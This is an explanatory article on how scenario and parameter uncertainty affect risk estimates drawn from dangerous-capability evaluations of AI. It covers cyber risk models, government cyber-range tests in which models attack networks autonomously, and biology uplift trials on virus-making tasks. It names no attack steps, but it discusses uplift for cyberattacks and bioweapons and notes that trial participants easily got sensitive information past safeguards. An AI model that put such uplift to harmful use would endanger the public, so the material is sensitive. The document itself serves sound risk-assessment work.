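# Scenario uncertainty and parameter uncertainty in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

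## What scenario uncertainty and parameter uncertainty are

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The result is usually a score, either the share of tasks the model completed or the share of people who completed a task with its help. To estimate harm from a score, an analyst has to specify scenarios, meaning who uses the model, against whom and by what route, and then put a number on each step. Scenario uncertainty is not knowing which scenarios belong in the analysis or how much each one matters. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the value of a quantity within a scenario the analyst has already settled on. Both terms come from exposure assessment, the branch of environmental science that estimates how and how much people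 come into contact with pollutants.

It is easy to measure what a model can do without estimating the harm that could follow. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risk itself. Their paper, from the organisation SaferAI, is one of the fuller attempts to estimate risk from capabilities, and most of the AI examples below come from it.

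### One result under two scenarios

In an invented evaluation, researchers ask 800 people with little security training to break into a simulated company network. Half have the AI model and half have only a search engine. Of the 400 people with the model, 80 succeed (20%), compared with 40 of the 400 without it (10%). Uplift is the increase in success, or in harm, when people have the model, compared with a stated baseline without it. Here the uplift is 10 percentage points, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points.

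Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most $10 million a year of added damage. One analyst considers novices who extort small firms, with 1,000 attempts a year and $20,000 of damage per success. Ten extra successes per hundred attempts come to 100 extra successes a year, or $2 million, with an interval of $1 million to $3 million. Another analyst considers novices who attack hospitals, with 50 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success. The same rate gives five extra successes a year, or $50 million, with an interval of $25 million to $75 million.

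Both analysts used the same measurement and made no arithmetic mistakes, yet one interval lies entirely below the limit and the other entirely above it. Repeating the evaluation with ten times as many participants would narrow both intervals but would not resolve the disagreement.

Hospitals may well defend their networks better than the researchers defended the simulated one, in which case the ten points would not carry over. Whether they do is a question about which scenario to believe, and nothing in the evaluation could settle it.

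The two analysts differ over the threat scenario, which is a stated combination of actor, target and method by which a capability leads to harm. Murray and colleagues use the same parts but call the method a "vector". Two parts of the scenario often stay implicit, the user population and the exposure pathway. The user population is the group of people the analyst assumes are using the model, with a stated size, skill and intent. The exposure pathway is the route from the model's capability to harm, including how users get access to the model and which barriers and defences stand in between. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar concept for chemicals. Its *Exposure Assessment Tools by Approaches* describes an exposure scenario as a set of facts, assumptions and inferences about how exposure takes place.

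The baseline is also a choice, and it can change the results substantially. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI. If the control group in the invented trial had used last year's AI model, and 15% of them had succeeded, the uplift would have been five points and every figure for added harm would have halved. Both baselines are legitimate, but the first measures what AI as a whole adds, and the second what releasing this one model adds to the AI already in circulation.

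### Risk as a list of scenarios, and the basic equation

The standard formal definition of risk already has the scenario in it. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, proposed in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? They defined risk as the set of all the answers:

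R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequence. By this definition, "$2 million a year" is an incomplete statement of risk because it doesn't specify a scenario. Kaplan and Garrick also objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. That product is the same for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1 million, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. Their own definition depends on the list of scenarios being long enough, and the list omits any scenario that nobody thought of.

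Within one scenario, analysts commonly work with an equation of this form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues use a version with four factors, in which attempts per year is the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each one makes. They then break the probability of success into steps. If an attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 (each given that the earlier steps succeeded), it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Added harm is the result with the model minus the baseline result.

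An AI model can raise any of the factors. It may attract new attackers, let each one work faster, or make a successful attack more damaging, for instance by helping to extract a larger ransom. The invented trial measured only the probability of success. Suppose the model also raises attempts on small firms from 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Harm with the model is then 1,500 × 0.20 × $20,000 = $6 million, against $2 million at the baseline. The added harm is $4 million instead of the first analyst's $2 million, even though the evaluation result is the same.

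The table divides the small-firm analysis into choices the analyst makes before any calculation and values the analyst then estimates.

| Ingredient | Choice or value | In the small-firm example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and user population | Choice | Novices with little security training |
| Target | Choice | Small firms |
| Method and exposure pathway | Choice | Break-in and extortion, with ordinary public access to the model |
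| Baseline | Choice | The same kind of people with a search engine |
| Type of harm and period | Choice | Dollars of damage in one year |
| Attempts | Value | 1,000 a year |
| Probability of success | Value | 10% without the model, 20% with it |
| Harm per success | Value | $20,000 |

The parameter values depend on the scenario choices. Nobody can estimate "attempts per year" without first knowing who is attempting what. Switching the target from small firms to hospitals changed two of the three numbers in the equation.

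### Scenario, model and parameter uncertainty

Exposure assessors have distinguished scenario uncertainty from parameter uncertainty for more than thirty years. According to EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011), the agency adopted a division into scenario, parameter and model uncertainty in 1992. The World Health Organization's guidance on chemical exposure (WHO, 2008) uses the same three categories. EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) replaced the 1992 text and kept the division, but calls parameter uncertainty "sampling or measurement uncertainty".

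Model uncertainty is doubt about which equations or causal structure correctly link the quantities. EPA's usual example is a two-dimensional model of an aquifer, which is a three-dimensional body of water-bearing rock. The AI risk equation also simplifies by multiplying attempts by probability of success as though neither affected the other, but people may well try more often when they expect to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left this link out for computational reasons. Two analysts who agree on the scenario and on today's value of every input could still disagree about what happens when the success rate doubles, if only one of them uses an equation in which attempts also rise.

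As for scenario uncertainty, EPA's handbook traces it to four sources, and each has a ready counterpart in AI.

Descriptive errors are factual errors that carry into the scenario. An analyst might believe that people can reach a model only through the developer's monitored service, when copies without safeguards are circulating. The analyst would then assume the wrong user population, pathway and barriers, however carefully they estimated the probabilities.

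Aggregation errors come from lumping unlike things together, typically by assuming that a population is homogeneous, and they can be large. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 yearly attacks come from novices, who succeed 2% of the time and do $20,000 of damage per success, and the other 100 come from experienced criminals, who succeed 50% of the time and do $1 million. Calculated separately for each group, expected yearly harm is $360,000 plus $50 million. An analyst who multiplies all 1,000 attacks by the average success rate (6.8%) and the average damage ($118,000) gets about $8 million, less than a sixth of the right answer. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them ignores the fact that the attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage.

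Errors of professional judgement affect which scenarios, populations and pathways an analyst includes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a possible case in their own work. Their selection method favours kinds of attack that have been common in the past, while some experts expect AI to produce new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with a self-spreading program. They defend the choice by arguing that novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This defence is reasonable, but it also rests on judgement, and it weakens over longer periods.

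Incomplete analysis means that an assessment leaves out something important. EPA's *Uncertainty and Variability*, a question-and-answer page for assessors, gives the example of an exposure pathway that nobody considered. Fault diagrams for AI attacks can also miss pathways, so analysts can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds by some route they have not drawn. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, but state that they do not claim to have covered every path. Such gaps are hard to detect from inside the model. The US National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter in their 2009 review of risk assessment, warns that standard quantitative methods cannot capture "unknown unknowns", factors the assessor is unaware of.

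The definition that EPA takes from the WHO refers to specifying a scenario "consistent with the scope and purpose of the assessment", so the right scenario depends partly on what the assessment is for. An insurer of small businesses and a health ministry could choose different scenarios from the two above, and neither would be wrong. EPA's 2019 guidelines use a broader term, decision uncertainty, for doubts about the data together with doubts about how to formulate the problem. Under the guidelines, weighing such factors is a matter for the decision-maker as well as the scientist. More data would help an analyst who does not know whether novices attack hospitals, but it would do much less for a regulator who has not decided whether its concern is hospitals or small firms.

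### Variability is something else

Scenario uncertainty and parameter uncertainty are both gaps in knowledge. Variability is a real difference between people, attacks or years, and it would remain even if knowledge were perfect. EPA's handbook uses lead in drinking water to illustrate the distinction. People drink different amounts of water, and a survey can describe that variation but not remove it. The risk model may also use a single constant for how much of the lead passes from the water into the blood. Scientists may be unsure of its value, but better research can reduce that uncertainty.

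In the hypothetical trial, some participants were far more able than others. Quadrupling the sample would halve the width of the interval around the estimated uplift, from roughly 5–15 points to 7.5–12.5. It would not reduce the differences in ability, but it would make the estimate of those differences more precise.

Damage also varies from year to year by chance. Suppose an analyst knew that there would be 50 attacks on hospitals in a year, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The expected number of successes is ten, but chance alone would produce between five and fifteen in about 95 years out of 100, causing between $50 million and $150 million of damage. Someone deciding how much to keep in an emergency fund needs that range, but judging whether the 20% estimate is accurate requires a different one.

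Readers can therefore learn little from a reported interval until they know which of these it includes. Murray and colleagues' intervals include the experts' uncertainty about each quantity but not the variation from one outcome to the next. They expect this omission to understate total risk where a few extreme events account for much of the harm. Separating the two requires a simulation with one sampling loop inside another, which they mention as an extension but did not use.

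### Where the boundary blurs

EPA's own documents don't separate the categories cleanly. Its 2019 guidelines illustrate scenario uncertainty with an assessor who applies a study of people's activities in the south-western United States to New England. A table in the same chapter illustrates parameter uncertainty with an assessor who applies city data to a rural population, though the two errors seem to be of the same kind. The agency's question-and-answer page also lists measurement errors and model uncertainty among the causes of scenario uncertainty. An AI trial that uses university students to stand in for criminals could fall under either category.

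A more important case is the share of attackers who are novices. In the small-firm scenario, with 1,000 attempts a year and $20,000 per success, we can suppose that novices gain 5 to 15 points from the model, while experienced attackers, who hardly need it, gain one.

An analyst may fix the share at 90% as part of the scenario. The added harm is then between $0.9 million and $2.7 million, and the whole of that range comes from doubt about the novices' uplift. With the share fixed at 20%, the range is about $0.4 million to $0.8 million, which does not even overlap with the other. Or the analyst may treat the share as an uncertain parameter somewhere between 20% and 90%. The range then runs from about $0.4 million to $2.7 million. (These are the lowest and highest combinations; a simulation that gave a probability to each value would usually report something narrower.)

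All of these calculations use the same evidence, but they differ in whether the reported interval includes uncertainty about who the attackers are. A range of $0.9 million to $2.7 million looks more precise than one of $0.4 million to $2.7 million only because the analyst has replaced part of the uncertainty with an assumption about the attackers. A reader who sees the interval without that assumption will think it covers all of the uncertainty.

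Any choice can mathematically be turned into a parameter. The National Academies define a parameter as a term that stays fixed during one run of a model but that the analyst can change between runs, and the choice between small firms and hospitals as targets could be such a term. But some choices require more of the model to change than others. Moving the share of novices from 90% to 20% leaves the equation and every other input the same, and surveys or police records might support a range for it. Moving from small firms to hospitals changes the number of attempts, the defences and the damage together, and someone would still have to say how probable each target is. The share of novices is therefore a good candidate for a parameter when there is evidence about it. Without evidence, a range of 20% to 90% is little more than a choice, and it would be more honest to report separate results for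 a few stated shares than to blend them into one interval.

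## How threat scenarios are chosen and what the choice changes

The invented trial started with two given scenarios, but a real analysis has to choose a few from hundreds, and the rules for choosing affect the result before anyone estimates a number. SaferAI's work on cyberattacks illustrates this because the researchers wrote down their rules. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's general method to AI-assisted crime, espionage and sabotage. They built a risk model for each of nine scenarios and estimated the yearly damage with and without AI.

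### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

For attackers, the researchers used a five-level scale of "operational capacity" (OC) from RAND, a US research organisation. It runs from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets, they used the US and UK governments' lists of critical sectors, such as energy and healthcare. For methods, they started from seven types of attack that Google DeepMind had identified. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method.

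The researchers made two choices that narrowed the range of scenarios before any filtering. They merged the sectors into four groups and put healthcare with banks, commercial premises and IT companies among the "financially attractive and data-rich" targets. They also measured all harm in dollars, for simplicity, while acknowledging that cyberattacks can kill people. Under SaferAI's scheme, the small firms and the hospitals in the invented example would probably fall into the same group, and a patient's death would count only if it were assigned a dollar value.

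The researchers then shortened the list by favouring attacks that had been common, removing unrealistic combinations, keeping only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, and dropping near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped them revise the list over several rounds.

The preference for common attacks depends on incomplete records. Some victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and others never notice the attack. A method can therefore look rare either because few people use it or because victims rarely notice or report it.

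The realism filter removed scenarios such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't do this. But that judgement is based on what hobbyists have been able to do so far, and whether AI will change it is one of the main questions a risk model should help answer. Murray and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which amateurs attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. They assume that nobody attempts this today, so the baseline is zero. The study reports uplift as harm with AI divided by harm without it, which is undefined when the baseline is zero. An analyst would have to estimate the number of future attempts directly, with no current figure to scale up.

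The filter for expected uplift matters most for interpreting the results, because it selects scenarios partly by the result the evaluation is meant to measure. Suppose there are 100 realistic scenarios and AI raises the risk in 30 of them. Researchers pick nine in which they expect a rise, and they are right about seven. Their finding of "seven out of nine" would be correct but a poor guide to the other 91, where the risk rises in only 23.

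Dropping scenarios in which AI adds no harm is reasonable if the aim is to total the harm that AI adds, because they don't change the total. But this filter is also likely to remove scenarios in which AI helps attackers in a way that nobody expected, and scenarios in which it helps defenders more than attackers. Leaving out the first kind makes the total too low and leaving out the second makes it too high, so it is hard to know which way the total is wrong.

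Dropping near-duplicate scenarios saves work but can undercount damage, because similar attacks can all happen in the same year. If five variants of extortion each add $10 million of damage and the analyst models only one, the result covers a fifth of that damage unless the analyst scales it up to represent the others. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to narrow a scenario to make their estimates more accurate, and that covering much more of the total risk from cyberattacks would take many more than nine models.

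### Starting from recorded misuse

Google DeepMind's selection looks more empirical. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Not all of these were successful attacks, and some were as mundane as reading up on publicly known software flaws. The records also don't represent cyber incidents in general. The researchers combined them with detailed data on past breaches and a public list of major cyber events. They then chose types of attack by how common and severe they are and how much AI is likely to help with them. That left seven types, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or network until it stops working.

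Records of this kind are useful because they show what attackers have actually tried to do with AI, which SaferAI's researchers largely had to judge for themselves. But they have their own selection problem. The misuse data that Rodriguez and colleagues describe covers activity on Gemini, Google's AI model, by organised hacking groups that Google already knew about. It leaves out anyone who used another company's model, ran a model on their own computers or escaped notice, and those people could easily want different things from AI than these groups did.

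Starting from records can still mean selecting scenarios by the answer, since Google DeepMind's criteria also include likely benefit from AI. The two selections also aren't independent, because SaferAI took its methods from Google DeepMind's list. It then reworked them with experts because some entries, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack. Any resemblance between the lists is therefore weak evidence that either contains the right scenarios.

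Rodriguez and colleagues name severity as a criterion, so their list can include a rare but devastating attack. SaferAI doesn't list severity among its four filters, although its researchers did include sabotage of a large power company.

The lists also differ in how much they specify. Google DeepMind's seven entries name a method but no particular attacker or target, so nobody could calculate yearly harm from them. Rodriguez and colleagues used them to decide what to test. They looked for the bottlenecks in each type of attack, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill, and picked 50 challenges that cover those stages. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded 6% of the time on challenges about exploiting software flaws and 40% on those about avoiding detection.

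That model is long out of date, but the gap between the two figures shows how scenario choice affects an evaluation. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluations concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect stages such as evasion, so an evaluator following the usual practice would have measured the 6% but not the 40%.

### Results for the nine scenarios

SaferAI compared its baseline with the best AI available when it ran its simulations in October 2025. Expected yearly damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in two.

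| Attacker | Target | Method | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Small and mid-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher |
| Very small criminal group (OC2) | Data-rich organisations, such as healthcare providers | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| Very small criminal group (OC2) | Small and mid-sized firms | Stealing login details for sale | Higher |
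| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Denial of service | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level group (OC4) | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level group (OC4) | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
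| Top state unit (OC5) | Defence and aerospace contractor | Espionage | Lower |

The largest relative increase was for amateurs who use phishing. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the size of the increase. People often argue about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts, and in these models the answer varies with the rest of the scenario.

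The exceptions also depend on the measure. The probability that an attack succeeds rises with AI in every scenario except data theft and espionage. In the scenario with ransomware against large firms, the expected damage falls even though attacks become more likely to succeed. Another term in the equation must have dropped, and the paper points to the estimates of how much ransom the victims would pay.

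SaferAI gives two explanations for why estimated risk fell below the baseline in two scenarios, and thinks they work together. The first is that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, and small drops in several factors multiply into a large drop overall. The second is an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and SaferAI used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight. In the two lower-risk scenarios, the model often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the extreme values that had kept the baseline average high.

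Friction is the weaker explanation, because an attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it and, according to the language model's reasoning, top state hackers would probably limit the problem. "Lower" in the table is therefore better read as "no clear increase" than as evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful. The narrowed ranges also lowered some factors in the denial-of-service scenario and in both scenarios with very small criminal groups, but increases in other factors outweighed these reductions. The rise in those three scenarios may therefore be larger than the models show. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

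### Same attacker, larger target

Four of the nine scenarios form two pairs. The two scenarios in each pair have the same attacker and general method and differ only in the size of the target. SaferAI included them to find out whether AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims.

In the two ransomware scenarios, a syndicate of about ten people attacks either a firm with 75 to 250 employees, hoping for about $100,000, or a firm with up to a few thousand employees, hoping for about $1 million. With AI, more attackers go after small firms, and the number of successful attacks on them rises sharply. For large firms, the number of attackers hardly changes and successful attacks rise only modestly. Murray and colleagues see no clear sign of criminals moving to larger targets. The same artefact may explain some of the difference, since it affected the large-firm estimates and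 the researchers don't report it for the small-firm ones.

The results differ for the two sabotage scenarios, which target a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers and a multi-state company with seven to nine million. As AI improves, the larger company attracts more attackers relative to the smaller one, especially once the AI can do every task in the tests SaferAI used. Yet successful attacks rise less against the larger company. An analyst would therefore conclude that AI shifts the danger towards larger targets if they counted attackers, but towards smaller ones if they counted successful attacks.

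Neither count measures harm. SaferAI puts the economic stakes at the larger company at roughly ten times those at the smaller one. Suppose a successful attack costs $100 million at the smaller company and $1 billion at the larger, and that AI adds one successful attack per decade at the smaller company but only 0.2 at the larger. The added damage per decade is then $100 million at the smaller company and $200 million at the larger, so more of the added harm falls on the larger company even though its number of successful attacks rises less.

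### How the results have aged

The October 2025 results depend on what AI could do at the time, which SaferAI estimated from two public benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real flaws in real software. SaferAI used a Cybench score of 55%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a BountyBench score of 12.5%, from an OpenAI coding agent running o3. The BountyBench score was probably too low even then, because the benchmark's public rankings did not yet include newer models.

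Later models have overtaken these inputs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated attacks on whole networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that tried it and never finished. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

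SaferAI designed its risk models so that an analyst can enter a higher benchmark score and get a new estimate of harm. In its calculations, an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks brought significantly more total risk than the AI of October 2025. But entering a new score does not change the list of scenarios, which the researchers chose by judging what was realistic, and where AI would help, from what they knew in 2025. If amateurs with newer AI could attack critical infrastructure, raising the score in all nine risk models would not add that risk to the estimate, because none of them covers that scenario.

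### A test environment is also a scenario

AISI's ranges measure capability under assumptions chosen by whoever builds them about what the attacker starts with and how the target responds. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack. The network has no active defenders and lacks defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

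The attacker's budget is part of the scenario too. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to that limit, and AISI expects it would have improved further with more tokens. A criminal with little money and a well-funded state would therefore get different results from the same model on the same network.

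AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the result is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. An institute with only this range would have reported that no model could complete its simulated attack, even though Mythos Preview could already take over the network in the other range from start to finish.

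By May, AISI had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | None |

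With only ten attempts, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six, so the rise from three to six could partly be luck. More attempts would narrow both ranges, but they would still not include a defender.

The lack of defenders in the test range hardly matters for some scenarios. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had gained access, and many small firms may fit that description. For a bank with a security team on duty, the analyst also needs to know what share of otherwise successful attacks the team would stop, which the range did not measure. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time when nobody is defending. If defenders stop half of those successful attacks, the success rate falls to 30%, and if they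 stop nine in ten, it falls to 6%. The estimate of harm then differs by a factor of five.

AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Scores on those ranges will not be directly comparable with scores on the earlier ones. A future model that finishes a defended network in 2 of 10 attempts may well be more capable than the one that finished an undefended network in 6.

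## Which users the evaluation assumes

AISI's cyber ranges have no human user, because the model attacks the network by itself. In biology, a person still has to do much of the work by hand, so the result of an evaluation depends partly on who that person is. A model that is useless to an arts student may greatly help someone who already works in a laboratory. Trials can measure what people with a given level of skill achieve, but an analyst has to use other evidence to estimate how many users there are and what they intend.

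### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had no AI.

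The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three of the five tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. They calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The difference in percentage points is more informative. A standard interval for it runs from about −10 to +7 points, so an uplift near the 22 points they had planned for is very unlikely for these users and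 models.

Partial results favoured AI. In the cell-culture task, where participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is the best single summary of the trial, but it deserves less weight than the registered result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

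These results apply to a particular kind of user. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had four hours of training in using AI, a fully equipped laboratory, hourly pay and no human help. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that novices who were better at using AI might have benefited more from the same models. Using AI more didn't seem to help, since heavy users were not clearly more successful at cell culture than light users.

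### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Participants attempted eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

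Both studies used mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model generation can't explain much of the gap between 1.4 and 4.16. Differences in safeguards probably don't explain it either, because the laboratory participants had the less restricted models and still gained less. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Neither study can show what later models would add.

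The tasks probably explain most of it. Hong and colleagues' data support this, because the benefit varied from task to task while the users and models stayed the same. AI helped with cell culture, where it could give step-by-step instructions, but not with a task that required it to analyse genetic sequences, where it often made mistakes. Physical skill matters too. Both laboratory groups had YouTube and rated it as more helpful than any single AI model.

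Part of the gap also comes from how the studies measured success. A fourfold increase is possible only where people start from a low score. In the laboratory study, 55.3% of participants succeeded at cell culture without AI, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 1.8.

It is harder to determine how much the users contributed. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, which may have helped. Their sample of novices is also thinner than the interval suggests. Just ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written or multiple-choice questions that made up six of the eight task sets. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks.

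The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices must have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. Evaluating the models alone would have overestimated what these users could do with them.

Neither study gave AI to trained biologists, so neither provides a figure for how much AI helps experts. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the experts worked without AI, so the comparison shows only how far AI can make up for missing training. Hong and colleagues point to demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers, and suggest that experts may benefit more than novices because they can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions.

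### What an average can hide

Each trial reports an average over the people its researchers happened to recruit. If the participants fall into groups, the average uplift is

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the uplift in group i and wᵢ is that group's share of the participants. The weights come from recruitment, and the people who might misuse the model could be a very different mix.

Suppose 90% of participants have no training and succeed 2% of the time with or without AI. The other 10% have some training, and AI raises their success rate from 20% to 50%. Overall success rises from 3.8% to 6.8%, so the researchers report an uplift of three points, although the uplift is zero for the untrained group and 30 points for the trained group. If half of real attackers have some training, the average uplift among attackers is 15 points, five times the reported figure. The average can even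 be zero if AI helps one group and misleads another, so that the gains and losses cancel out.

The obvious remedy is to report each group separately, but this takes far more participants. Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit of AI varied with reasoning ability, experience in biology or experience with AI. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, and they found no clear differences. But with 153 participants split into two equal halves, the margin of error on the difference in uplift between the halves would have been about 30 percentage points. AI could have helped one half by 25 points and the other by almost nothing, and the researchers would probably have missed the difference.

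Users also differ in persistence. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, which is the standard approach. The gap in cell culture was 13.5 percentage points across all participants, and a statistically significant 17.2 points (79.7% against 62.5%) among the 128 who kept attending. The second figure is weaker evidence, because the people who stayed may differ between the two groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances. An analyst worried about determined attackers still has some reason to look at it, but one who expects most attackers to give up early should use the figure for the full group.

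### Three populations in one model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows what happens when an analyst models different users separately. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote the report for GovAI, a research organisation. It covers one scenario, in which a "lone wolf" deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A lone wolf here is one person, or a group of up to five, whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. His model has six parameters:

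expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money to buy the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O concerns practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police. R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who can afford the equipment.

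The report's text defines O as the share who succeed, but its results tables label O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The arithmetic matches the text's definition. Righetti starts with 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus, applies a value of 65%, and ends with 22,000 who could also carry out the rest of the plan. If 65% were the share stopped, fewer than 12,000 would remain.

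He then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds, each defined by an evaluation result. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months. In the second, a panel of security experts rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The table gives his central values before and after, with the resulting number of attempts by capable people. The last two rows are calculated from his values.

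| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a known virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Get past practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.16 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |
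| Share of capable attempts | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

Righetti kept O the same because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. Better planning advice should help people get past obstacles. But the few STEM graduates who could make a virus today are unusually able, and AI would add many who are less able.

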